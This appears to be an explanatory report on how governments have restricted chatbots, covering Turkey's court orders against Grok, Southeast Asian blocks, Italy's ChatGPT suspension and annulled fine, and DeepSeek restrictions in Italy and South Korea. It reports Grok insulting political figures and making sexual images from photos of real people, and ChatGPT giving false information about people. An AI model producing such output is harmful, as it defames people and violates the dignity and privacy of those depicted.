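# National bans, court-ordered blocks and platform-law referrals against misbehaving chatbots

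## What can a government do about a chatbot that breaks its rules?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, and most of the big ones can now also make and edit pictures. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known, in November 2022. Its rivals include DeepSeek, from a Chinese company of the same name, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI (which SpaceX took over in February 2026 and which now trades as SpaceXSI). Governments have acted against all three. Italy's privacy regulator halted ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, several countries restricted DeepSeek in 2025, and Grok has faced court orders in Turkey, blocks in Southeast Asia and investigations in the European Union and Britain.

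Hardly any of this happened under a law about AI. Officials used powers they already had over personal data, internet access, consumer protection and, more recently, large online platforms. One exception is the EU ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. It took effect at the start of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

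Legal powers that predate chatbots were designed for other targets. A data protection authority gives orders to whoever handles personal data, a telecoms regulator to internet companies, and the European Commission to a platform. None of them can simply switch off a chatbot, partly because it is not a single thing.

### Model, service, platform and delivery

The model is the trained AI system that produces the chatbot's answers. A provider offers it through a service, the app or website that people use. Sometimes the provider also builds it into a platform, such as a social network. The service can reach a phone only through companies that had no part in making it. Apple and Google distribute the app through their stores, and internet providers carry the traffic.

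The name "Grok" refers to several things. xAI trains a line of models under that name and offers them through a phone app, a website, Tesla cars and the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. On X, Grok is both a chat window and an ordinary-looking account that replies in public when a user mentions it in a post.

News outlets reported in September 2025 that a Turkish court had ordered a block on Grok's X account. The order did not affect the chat window, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. If X had complied, people in Turkey would have lost Grok's public replies but kept the chatbot, including the separate app, which does not depend on the account. The model would have kept running everywhere. X had not complied by 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over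 national security concerns*. An Ankara ruling in July was narrower and covered 50 of the account's posts, which Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) described as "some content".

A measure can also cover Grok on X but miss the standalone app, or the reverse. After X restricted image generation in January 2026, the standalone app could still produce explicit pictures, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. When Indonesia blocked Grok that month, *Grok blocked* (2026), in the Indonesia newsletter Nusantara Notes, reported that its writer could still open Grok inside X.

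The model is the hardest part of a chatbot for a government to reach. In March 2024 xAI published the weights of Grok-1, the numbers that make up the trained model, and DeepSeek publishes its weights too. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machines, and an order to the company doesn't affect those copies. A closed model is easier to withdraw because it runs only where its provider allows. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration placed export controls on them, though under none of the laws above. Masnick (2026) likened the controls to treating AI as a weapon.

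### Three laws behind most of the cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed what organisations may do with information about identifiable people since 2018. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. National data protection authorities, such as Italy's Garante, enforce it. Under the "one-stop shop" system, a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's authority. A company without a main establishment in the EU may have to deal with any of the national authorities.

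The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets duties for online platforms and search engines. Anyone can report content to a hosting service as illegal, and the service must then decide what to do. The strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. These services must identify and reduce the harms they may cause across society.

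Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 broadly covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things. Ofcom (2026), the media regulator that enforces the Act, explained this in February 2026 when people asked why it was investigating X and not xAI.

### The measures and whom they bind

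Governments have used nine kinds of measure against chatbots.

| Measure | Who can order or start it | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop processing personal data | A data protection authority | The provider | Days; it can take effect on receipt | The provider, often by geoblocking the country |
| Court or ministry block | A court in Turkey or Britain; a ministry or communications regulator in Southeast Asia | Internet companies, or the platform where the order covers posts or an account | Days in Turkey and Southeast Asia; much longer in Britain | Internet companies or the platform |
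| App-store removal | The provider itself, often under pressure from a regulator; some authorities can order it | The provider or the app store | Days | The provider, Apple and Google; copies already on phones may keep working |
| Ban on government devices | A government, as employer | Public bodies and their staff | At once | Government IT departments |
| Notice under Article 16 of the DSA | Anyone, including a public authority | The hosting service, which must consider it but need not agree | No fixed deadline | The hosting service |
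| Referral to the European Commission | A national government or authority | Nobody, until the Commission acts | No fixed deadline | The Commission, if it takes up the case |
| Systemic-risk proceedings under the DSA | The European Commission | A very large platform or search engine | Months to years, though interim measures are possible | The platform, under the Commission's supervision |
| Consumer-law commitments | A consumer authority, which accepts the company's offer | The provider, if the commitments are binding | Months | The provider |
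| Fine | A data protection authority, the Commission or Ofcom | The provider or platform | Often more than a year | The company, or the courts if it refuses to pay |

Authorities can take some measures quickly because they don't have to finish investigating first. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the Garante's 2023 order against ChatGPT took effect when OpenAI received it, and that the full inquiry came afterwards. The Garante questioned DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, received a reply on the 29th and issued its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025) the next day. Turkey's process is also short. A prosecutor applies for a ban, a penal court approves it and the telecoms authority BTK enforces it, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Indonesia, Malaysia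 and the Philippines could act within days in January 2026 because they had years of practice at blocking pornography and gambling sites, as Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok*.

The word "block" is often unclear about who cuts off access. In Italy, the Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in the country, and OpenAI itself shut those users out of ChatGPT. A provider that ignores such an order risks fines and even criminal penalties, but its website stays up unless somebody else takes it down. DeepSeek's website was still working in Italy on the day of the Garante's order, although the headline of the press release, Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale*, said the authority "blocks" DeepSeek. The companies behind DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied to them.

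Blocking is relatively slow in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to make broadband providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and it does not expect to do so routinely. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, explains that because the breach must be continuing, a site that geoblocks British users cannot be subject to a blocking order, even if it could easily return. Ofcom would like Parliament to change that and to let it order urgent interim steps without going through a court.

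Fines can be large, but they take a long time and courts can annul them. The maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover for the gravest GDPR breaches, 6% under the DSA and 10% under the Online Safety Act. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X, concerned the network's blue checkmarks, not Grok. It followed a two-year investigation, and X is now challenging it in the EU's General Court with the US government's backing, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Garante fined OpenAI nineteen months after the suspension of ChatGPT (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024), and a court later annulled the fine.

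A regulator also has to collect the fines it imposes. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million, but Griffiths could name only £135,000 as paid, by two of them. Most of the firms Ofcom had pursued were small and based abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily because they usually have British assets that a court can seize. That seems likely, though the figures so far can't confirm it.

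### Three complaints that headlines run together

Only some of the cases that journalists tend to call "chatbot bans" were reactions to a chatbot's output, meaning what it says or draws. The Turkish orders followed insults to President Erdoğan and to Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The Southeast Asian blocks followed sexual pictures that Grok had made from photos of real people. Indonesia's minister spoke of protecting "women, children, and the public" from fake pornography, as quoted in *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok* (Nusca, 2026).

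Italy's action against ChatGPT instead concerned how OpenAI handled personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people. This comes close to a complaint about output, but data protection law treats such information as inaccurate personal data, which determined the remedy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to publish notices, add an age gate, and let people object to the use of their data and have errors about themselves corrected or erased before the suspension could be lifted. None of these conditions would prevent a chatbot from insulting a president.

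Governments also worry that a foreign state could get access to the data or to the service itself. Officials in Australia and elsewhere banned DeepSeek from government devices because they feared that Chinese authorities could obtain whatever civil servants typed in. The Italian order against DeepSeek also objects to the storage of users' data in China, but treats it as a failure of data security under the GDPR, alongside more ordinary breaches such as a privacy policy available only in English.

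The widely reported "bans" on ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 were based on data handling or fear of Chinese access. Neither government had to show that the chatbot gave dangerous answers in general, and neither company would have had to make its chatbot's answers safer in general to get the restrictions lifted.

Headlines can also mislead about scale. The block reported in Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) applied only to work computers at Sweden's Government Offices, the ministries' administration. According to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), the objection was that the developers had no formal agreement with the offices, which put information security at risk. This concern did not involve a hostile state. Microsoft's Copilot stayed available, and some staff could still use ChatGPT and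 Claude through an internal platform.

One incident can also prompt several investigations. After the Grok pictures spread in January 2026, Ofcom examined whether X had done enough to limit illegal images on its network. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, separately examined whether X and xAI had processed people's personal data lawfully. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including whether it submitted a risk report beforehand. A company might comply with one of these sets of rules and still breach another.

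### The main cases by date

- 30 March 2023: Italy's Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT.
- 2 November 2024: The Garante fines OpenAI over ChatGPT.
- 30 January 2025: The Garante orders the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.
- February 2025: Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices.
- February 2025: DeepSeek pauses new downloads in South Korea after the privacy regulator steps in.
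- June 2025: Italy's competition authority opens a consumer-law case against DeepSeek over invented answers.
- June 2025: Berlin's data protection commissioner sends Apple and Google a notice about the DeepSeek app.
- 9 July 2025: An Ankara court orders the blocking of 50 posts from Grok's X account.
- July 2025: Poland's digital minister announces a referral of Grok to the European Commission.
- September 2025: A Turkish order to block Grok's whole X account becomes public.
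- 10 and 11 January 2026: Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok.
- 12 January 2026: Ofcom opens an investigation into X over Grok's images.
- 15 January 2026: The Philippines announces a block on Grok.
- 26 January 2026: The European Commission opens DSA proceedings against X over Grok.
- 3 February 2026: Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opens an investigation into X and xAI.
- 26 October 2026: Sweden's Government Offices block ChatGPT and Claude on staff computers.

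## What did Italy's suspension of ChatGPT achieve, and why was the fine annulled?

Italy's case against ChatGPT began with a software bug. On 20 March 2023, some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library and fixed it the same day. It also found that the bug might have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. This may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy. These figures come from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI and the fullest account of the case.

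The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report such a leak to the competent authority. OpenAI reported it on 23 March, but to the Irish authority. It was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland, which came into existence the next day, and assumed the Irish authority would tell the other authorities. The Garante learned of the leak from the press.

### The order of 30 March 2023

Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an emergency order under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority temporarily limit or ban the processing of personal data. The leak had drawn the Garante's attention, but the order was based on its four broader objections: poor information, the missing legal basis, false statements about people and the lack of age checks.

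OpenAI's privacy policy, available only in English, covered people who signed up for its services but not the far larger number whose data OpenAI had gathered from the web to train its models.

The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, which it must choose before it starts. They include consent, the performance of a contract and "legitimate interest", meaning the organisation's own need, provided people's rights do not outweigh it. The Garante saw no sign that OpenAI had chosen a ground before training ChatGPT.

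The Garante also feared that children could receive unsuitable answers, because OpenAI restricted the service to people over 13 but did nothing to enforce the limit at sign-up.

Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. The Garante gave the company 20 days to explain what it would do. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and immediately offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

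### Nine conditions for coming back

Talks followed, and OpenAI sent the Garante a letter of commitments. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order on nine conditions. ChatGPT could return only once OpenAI had met seven of them, which were due by 30 April, according to the Garante's press statement *ChatGPT* (2023). The other two had later deadlines. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and it reopened the service that day.

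Most of the conditions concerned people connecting from Italy. But OpenAI applied several of its changes across Europe and "in some cases" outside it, according to the Garante's announcement, quoted by VelvetMag (2023).

| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains models on personal data | 30 April | Published one for users and non-users | On its website, for anyone to read |
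| Let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI got from others | 30 April | Offered an online form and an email address | Europe |
| Let people have false data about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was impossible | 30 April | Took requests through the same form and by email, and said it was still researching correction | Europe |
| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they returned | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and showed existing users a pop-up | Links on the general website; the Garante required the pop-up only for Italy |
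| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Cited legitimate interest | Wherever the GDPR applies |
| Let users object to training on their own chats | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form | Europe |
| Ask users' age and turn away minors | 30 April | Barred under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed | Required only for Italy |
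| Verify users' age | Plan by 31 May, system by 30 September | Hired an outside company to check ages | Italy only |
| Run an information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Arranged an interview, newspaper notices and a web page without the Garante's agreement | Italy |

The notice and the forms benefited people who had never used ChatGPT. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the new page informed them that their data might be in the publicly available sources used for training. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in 2024 that non-users initially had no way to opt out, and that it created one after the Garante intervened.

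Other changes built on what OpenAI said it was already doing. It told the Garante that users had been able to keep their chats out of training since the launch by writing to customer support, and that it had added an online form in February 2023. The April changes made this opt-out easier to find, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes the resulting form as open to all European users. OpenAI also said that it had already chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis in a draft assessment dated 24 February. If so, the fifth condition mainly made OpenAI organize its reasoning for that choice.

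The age gate was looser than the one the Garante had ordered. The April order required OpenAI to exclude everyone under 18, based on the age they gave. OpenAI let in teenagers who said they had a parent's consent, and had no way to check whether they did. The Garante still accepted the arrangement and counted it in OpenAI's favour when setting the fine.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sharply criticizes how little formal enforcement Europe's investigations produced, but it credits the suspension with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. That seems right for the notices and objection forms. The article also suggests that pressure from European regulators helped push OpenAI to set up in Europe. This is less convincing because OpenAI founded its Irish company six days before the Garante's order, though the pressure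 may have hastened what came afterwards.

The Garante's nine conditions changed what people could learn about ChatGPT's training and whether they could object to it. None required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, or to retrain them from scratch, and the service returned with the same models, already trained on people's data.

### What OpenAI left undone

Age verification came months after ChatGPT's return. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and age estimates by AI, and said that Europe had no agreed standard. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI announced that it had chosen Yoti, an age-verification company.

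After a short trial, users in Italy could prove their age by scanning an identity document, using a credit card, or taking a selfie, from which Yoti's software estimated their age with an average error of about 1.8 years. Yoti passed only the result and a session number to OpenAI. For at least five months after ChatGPT's return, a child in Italy could get access by typing a false date of birth.

The information campaign failed. The Garante wanted announcements on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers, using a text agreed with OpenAI. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI presented an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website. It also proposed a video. Three days later, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not consulted anyone. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but in June the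 Garante judged the plan too weak to reach the public and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later said there had been a misunderstanding and that it had no marketing department at the time.

The campaign was meant to reach people who had never used ChatGPT. Such people have little reason to visit OpenAI's website, so they are unlikely to find the form for objecting to the use of their data. Everyone in Italy had the right to object, but news of it reached mainly ChatGPT's users and some newspaper readers.

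Correcting false statements was the hardest problem, and OpenAI did not solve it. A language model produces the words that its training has made most likely, so it has no file on each person that an employee could correct. OpenAI told the Garante that it tries to correct an error with further training and, where that fails, filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT falsely accused someone of a crime, it might therefore withhold information about them instead of correcting the accusation. The April order allowed erasure as a fallback, but filtering the answers does not remove anything from the model. OpenAI said that it also removes such data from the training of future models.

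In May 2024 a task force of Europe's data protection authorities concluded that warnings about unreliable answers are useful but do not release OpenAI from its duty of accuracy. In November the Garante wrote that the issue was far from resolved.

### Decision 755

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and reached its decision, number 755, on 2 November. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks combined, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the leak to the Garante. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign, this time for six months and with a text approved in advance.

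OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT started as a research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the GDPR's application depends on the provider's intention, and that a free, simple website open to the whole world showed an intention to offer a service. On that reading, the GDPR applied from the launch on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI's earliest document on the legal basis for training, the draft of 24 February 2023, came almost three months too late.

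Decision 755 was narrower than the size of the fine suggested. The Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to prove that it had chosen a legal basis before the launch, but did not settle whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on personal data from the web. It regarded that question as part of a continuing matter and sent it to the Irish authority, together with the complaint about false statements. These two issues arguably matter most to other developers, and they would have stayed open even if the fine had not been annulled.

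OpenAI appealed to the civil court in Rome, which suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The appeal had automatically suspended the order to run a campaign, so that campaign did not run either.

### Why the Irish office decided the case

Article 56 of the GDPR sets out the one-stop shop, which spares a company with an EU establishment from parallel investigations in every country where it has users. The authority in the country where the company is established becomes the "lead authority", which consults the other authorities concerned and adopts the decision.

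An establishment in this sense requires real and lasting activity, not just a registered company. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland on 15 February 2024, nearly eleven months after the company's founding. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and imposed the fine more than eight months later.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an establishment during a case. Both sides turned to a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority as long as nobody has taken a final decision.

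The Garante read this as a rule for continuing infringements. In its view, OpenAI had missed the 23 March 2023 deadline for reporting the leak and had lacked a documented legal basis when ChatGPT launched. Those infringements were complete before anyone recognised an Irish establishment, so the Garante kept jurisdiction over them and referred only the continuing ones to Ireland.

The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this reading on 18 March 2026. She reasoned that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, which does not exclude other kinds (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Continuing infringements are simply the ones most likely to be under investigation when a company moves.

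She also argued, more practically, that a court must establish whether the authority had the right to act before it examines the infringement. The Garante's approach would reverse that order, because a court cannot tell whether an infringement is over without examining it. The approach would also split a single case between several authorities, as had happened here.

The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the conduct should apply. Colla replied that the law had not changed but the facts had, because OpenAI now had an establishment. She added that other national authorities with cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland after February 2024.

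In her view, the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have passed them on the following month. She annulled all of Decision 755 and released OpenAI's guarantee. Because the question was new, she left each side to pay its own costs.

This was the first of OpenAI's ten objections. The judge did not examine the other nine, so she never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the €15 million fine was too high. She also did not annul the 2023 suspension or the conditions for lifting it, because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision.

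### Can anyone still judge the launch?

The most serious criticism, in Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), is that the judge explained how the Garante lost its power to act but not how the Irish authority could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from a company's establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The unreported leak is the clearest example, because the deadline for reporting it passed the day before OpenAI Ireland existed. No authority can punish that failure if Italy has lost the power to do so and Ireland never had it.

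They illustrate the risk with DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened a genuine office and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and end all the pending cases. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, says any foreign provider could copy this method by launching without an office, putting up with the emergency orders, and then establishing itself in a country of its choice before the fines arrive.

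Christakis and Monga also complain that the judge rejected the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. This is only partly fair, because she gave several reasons for not using the distinction as a test of competence, though she did not ask which of OpenAI's alleged infringements had ended.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) defends the ruling on the ground that the court's test is easy to apply. An authority must hand over the case unless it has already taken its final decision when the establishment gains recognition, so nobody needs to argue about when an infringement ended. The law firm presumes that the Irish authority will take up the charges against OpenAI, so that the file "merely changes hands".

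The judge seems to have the better case on the wording of the 2019 opinion, which covers "any" pending proceeding and has the new lead authority continue it. That is also the best answer to the fear of a legal vacuum, since transferring a case would make little sense if the new authority had no power to finish it. But the opinion is guidance, not law, and no authority has yet tested the point by punishing OpenAI for its launch. Christakis and Monga suggest putting the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which could settle it for every country.

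The judge's reliance on two earlier Italian rulings is harder to defend. In those rulings, the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy, and OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, that would mean the Garante could never have fined OpenAI, even before OpenAI had an Irish office. Yet the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

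Colla's ruling is a first-instance decision by a single judge. When PPC Land wrote about it in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. No appeal seems to have become public since.

The Irish authority has had the Garante's file on false statements and legitimate interest since late 2024. But by mid-March 2026, only the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period among European authorities, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. In June, ADVANT Nctm still expected the Irish authority to act on the remaining charges.

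Critics have long accused the Irish authority of being lenient with the American companies based there. The privacy group noyb, quoted by PPC Land, says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against them. But the authority can act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X permanently gave up the practice the following month. A lack of powers therefore doesn't easily explain its slowness over ChatGPT, at least where the alleged infringements are still going on.

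### The emergency power that remains

A national authority keeps some power over a company that sets up in another EU country. Article 66 of the GDPR lets it take provisional measures on its own territory, for up to three months, if people's rights need urgent protection. If it wants permanent measures, it can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision.

The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023, because OpenAI had no EU establishment. To suspend ChatGPT today over its handling of personal data, it would have to show urgency and work within the article's three-month limit. Three months might be enough to get a provider to respond, since the 2023 suspension lasted only 29 days from the order to the reopening, and OpenAI made most of its changes in that time. But the age checks were not due until six months after the order, and the fine came nineteen months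 after it. Article 66 could therefore reproduce the early pressure on OpenAI much more easily than the long follow-up.

The judge in Rome found that Article 66 did not apply to Decision 755. That seems right, because a fine for conduct in 2022 and 2023 does not protect anyone from an immediate danger.

The Garante can still act directly against companies with no EU establishment, as it did with OpenAI. It also did so in February 2023, when it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

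The same year, the Garante issued a provisional order against the operator of Clothoff, a "nudification" app. The operator is based in the British Virgin Islands, so no lead authority elsewhere in the EU can take over the case. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, published in July 2026, mentions the order but no fine and no decision to lift the order. A fine could be hard to collect if the company has no assets in Europe.

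## Why was DeepSeek restricted, and what did each restriction do?

Like Luka and the operator of Clothoff, DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the Garante could act against it directly. The company, based in Hangzhou, China, had offered a chatbot on its website since November 2023 and released an app worldwide on 15 January 2025. By the end of that month, the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American store, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

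Privacy regulators, security officials and Italy's consumer authority each acted against DeepSeek for a different reason.

### Italy's privacy order

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China, according to Garante privacy's *IA* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian stores. The removal was voluntary, although Pollina's article reporting that day that the app was unavailable was headlined *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*.

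When the Garante checked on 30 January, it could no longer find the app, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. The website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations there, citing large-scale attacks, but people with accounts could log in as usual. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was clearly offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied.

The order published by Garante Privacy lists several breaches besides the English-only privacy policy and the storage of data in China. DeepSeek breached its duty to cooperate by leaving the main questions unanswered in its reply. Its policy did not give a legal ground for each use of data. The company also had no representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of most foreign companies that serve people there.

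The 2023 order against ChatGPT was temporary, and within two weeks the Garante had replaced it with nine conditions. The DeepSeek order imposes a "definitive" limitation and sets no conditions for lifting it, although the Garante may decide otherwise when its investigation ends. The companies' replies probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI immediately offered to cooperate, while DeepSeek denied being subject to the law, which made it hard for the Garante to negotiate conditions.

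The order seems to have changed little for users at first, because the app was already gone and the order alone could not take down the website.

DeepSeek later fixed some of the faults the Garante had listed. In February 2025 it added a section for European users to its privacy policy. The December 2025 version gives a legal ground for each purpose, lists users' rights and states that DeepSeek stores data in China. The company appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. It chose Prighter, a Viennese firm, under pressure from the Greek authority, according to PULSE's *Too much data, too little protection*. But the data stayed in China, and Christakis and Raj described the Italian ban as still in force in January 2026.

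### Why every European authority could act at once

DeepSeek has no offices outside China, so the one-stop shop did not apply and each national authority could investigate it on behalf of people in that authority's country. Appointing Prighter as its representative did not change this, because a representative is a point of contact and does not count as an establishment.

Many authorities began looking into DeepSeek within weeks. The Irish and Croatian authorities sent it questions, and the French authority said it would do the same. Greece opened an investigation after a civil society group complained. The Dutch and Polish authorities examined how DeepSeek stored data in China, and consumer organisations complained to the authorities in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. Several German authorities began a coordinated investigation, and Berlin's authority later reported the app to Apple and Google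 as illegal content.

Of the European authorities that Christakis and Raj survey, only Italy's ordered DeepSeek to stop. Others only gave advice. Lithuania's State Data Protection Inspectorate urged people to think carefully before entering sensitive data, in *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*. Ireland's authority asked questions, but a year later nothing had become public about what followed.

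In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and stressed the need for a "quick response team". A task force can help authorities coordinate, but it does not replace a lead authority that takes the decision.

DeepSeek's lack of an EU office also complicates the most common complaint, that it sends Europeans' data to China. Berlin's authority relied on the GDPR's special rules for transferring data out of the EU, but Christakis argues that those rules do not fit this case. Under the Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not making a "transfer" in the legal sense. DeepSeek must still have a legal basis for using the data and keep it secure.

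Christakis seems right about the guidelines, and the Garante avoided the problem by relying on the duty of security instead. That choice could matter if DeepSeek challenged one of these cases in court.

### South Korea's ten-week pause

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, arguably achieved more than any European authority without banning DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no representative there either, so the Commission emailed its questions. Within days it found that DeepSeek was passing on data, including users' prompts, without proper consent. One recipient was Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

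On the Commission's recommendation, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. The pause stopped only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it, and the service still worked on computers, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek admitted it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law.

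The Commission then inspected DeepSeek's practices. The company had launched in South Korea with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only, which did not name a privacy officer or explain how DeepSeek would destroy data. The policy also mentioned collecting "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek said it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data.

DeepSeek said it sent data to Volcano to improve security and the user interface. The Commission considered whole prompts unnecessary for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. During the inspection, DeepSeek also wrote a Korean privacy policy, introduced age checks and let users keep their data out of AI training, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices*.

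The Commission published its findings on 24 April. It issued "correction recommendations" for clear breaches of the law and "improvement recommendations" for less certain ones, as Asia Business Daily explained. DeepSeek had to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already passed on and keep its policy available in Korean, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The Commission also advised DeepSeek to strengthen its security and delete data collected from minors.

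If DeepSeek accepted the corrections within ten days, they would have the force of a binding order. The company would then have 60 days to report on its progress, and the Commission planned to check at least twice. But an official told Asia Business Daily that DeepSeek could decide when to bring the app back.

The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after the pause began. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

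DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea after rebuffing Italy. To explain the difference, Christakis and Raj point to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement, the country's structures for holding companies to account, and DeepSeek's commercial interests. They also allow that DeepSeek may have picked the regulators it preferred to deal with, or that it may have had to set priorities as a small company under pressure in many countries.

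The regulators' methods may also have played a part. The Korean Commission asked for a pause and specified what DeepSeek should change, while the Garante declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful two days after its first letter. But DeepSeek had already denied that EU law applied to it, so the Garante's speed can't be the main explanation.

### Bans on government devices and networks

According to Christakis and Raj, authorities have banned DeepSeek from government devices in places including Australia, Taiwan, Czechia, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark. Officials feared that data would reach the Chinese authorities and that the software had security flaws. Some also objected that DeepSeek's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

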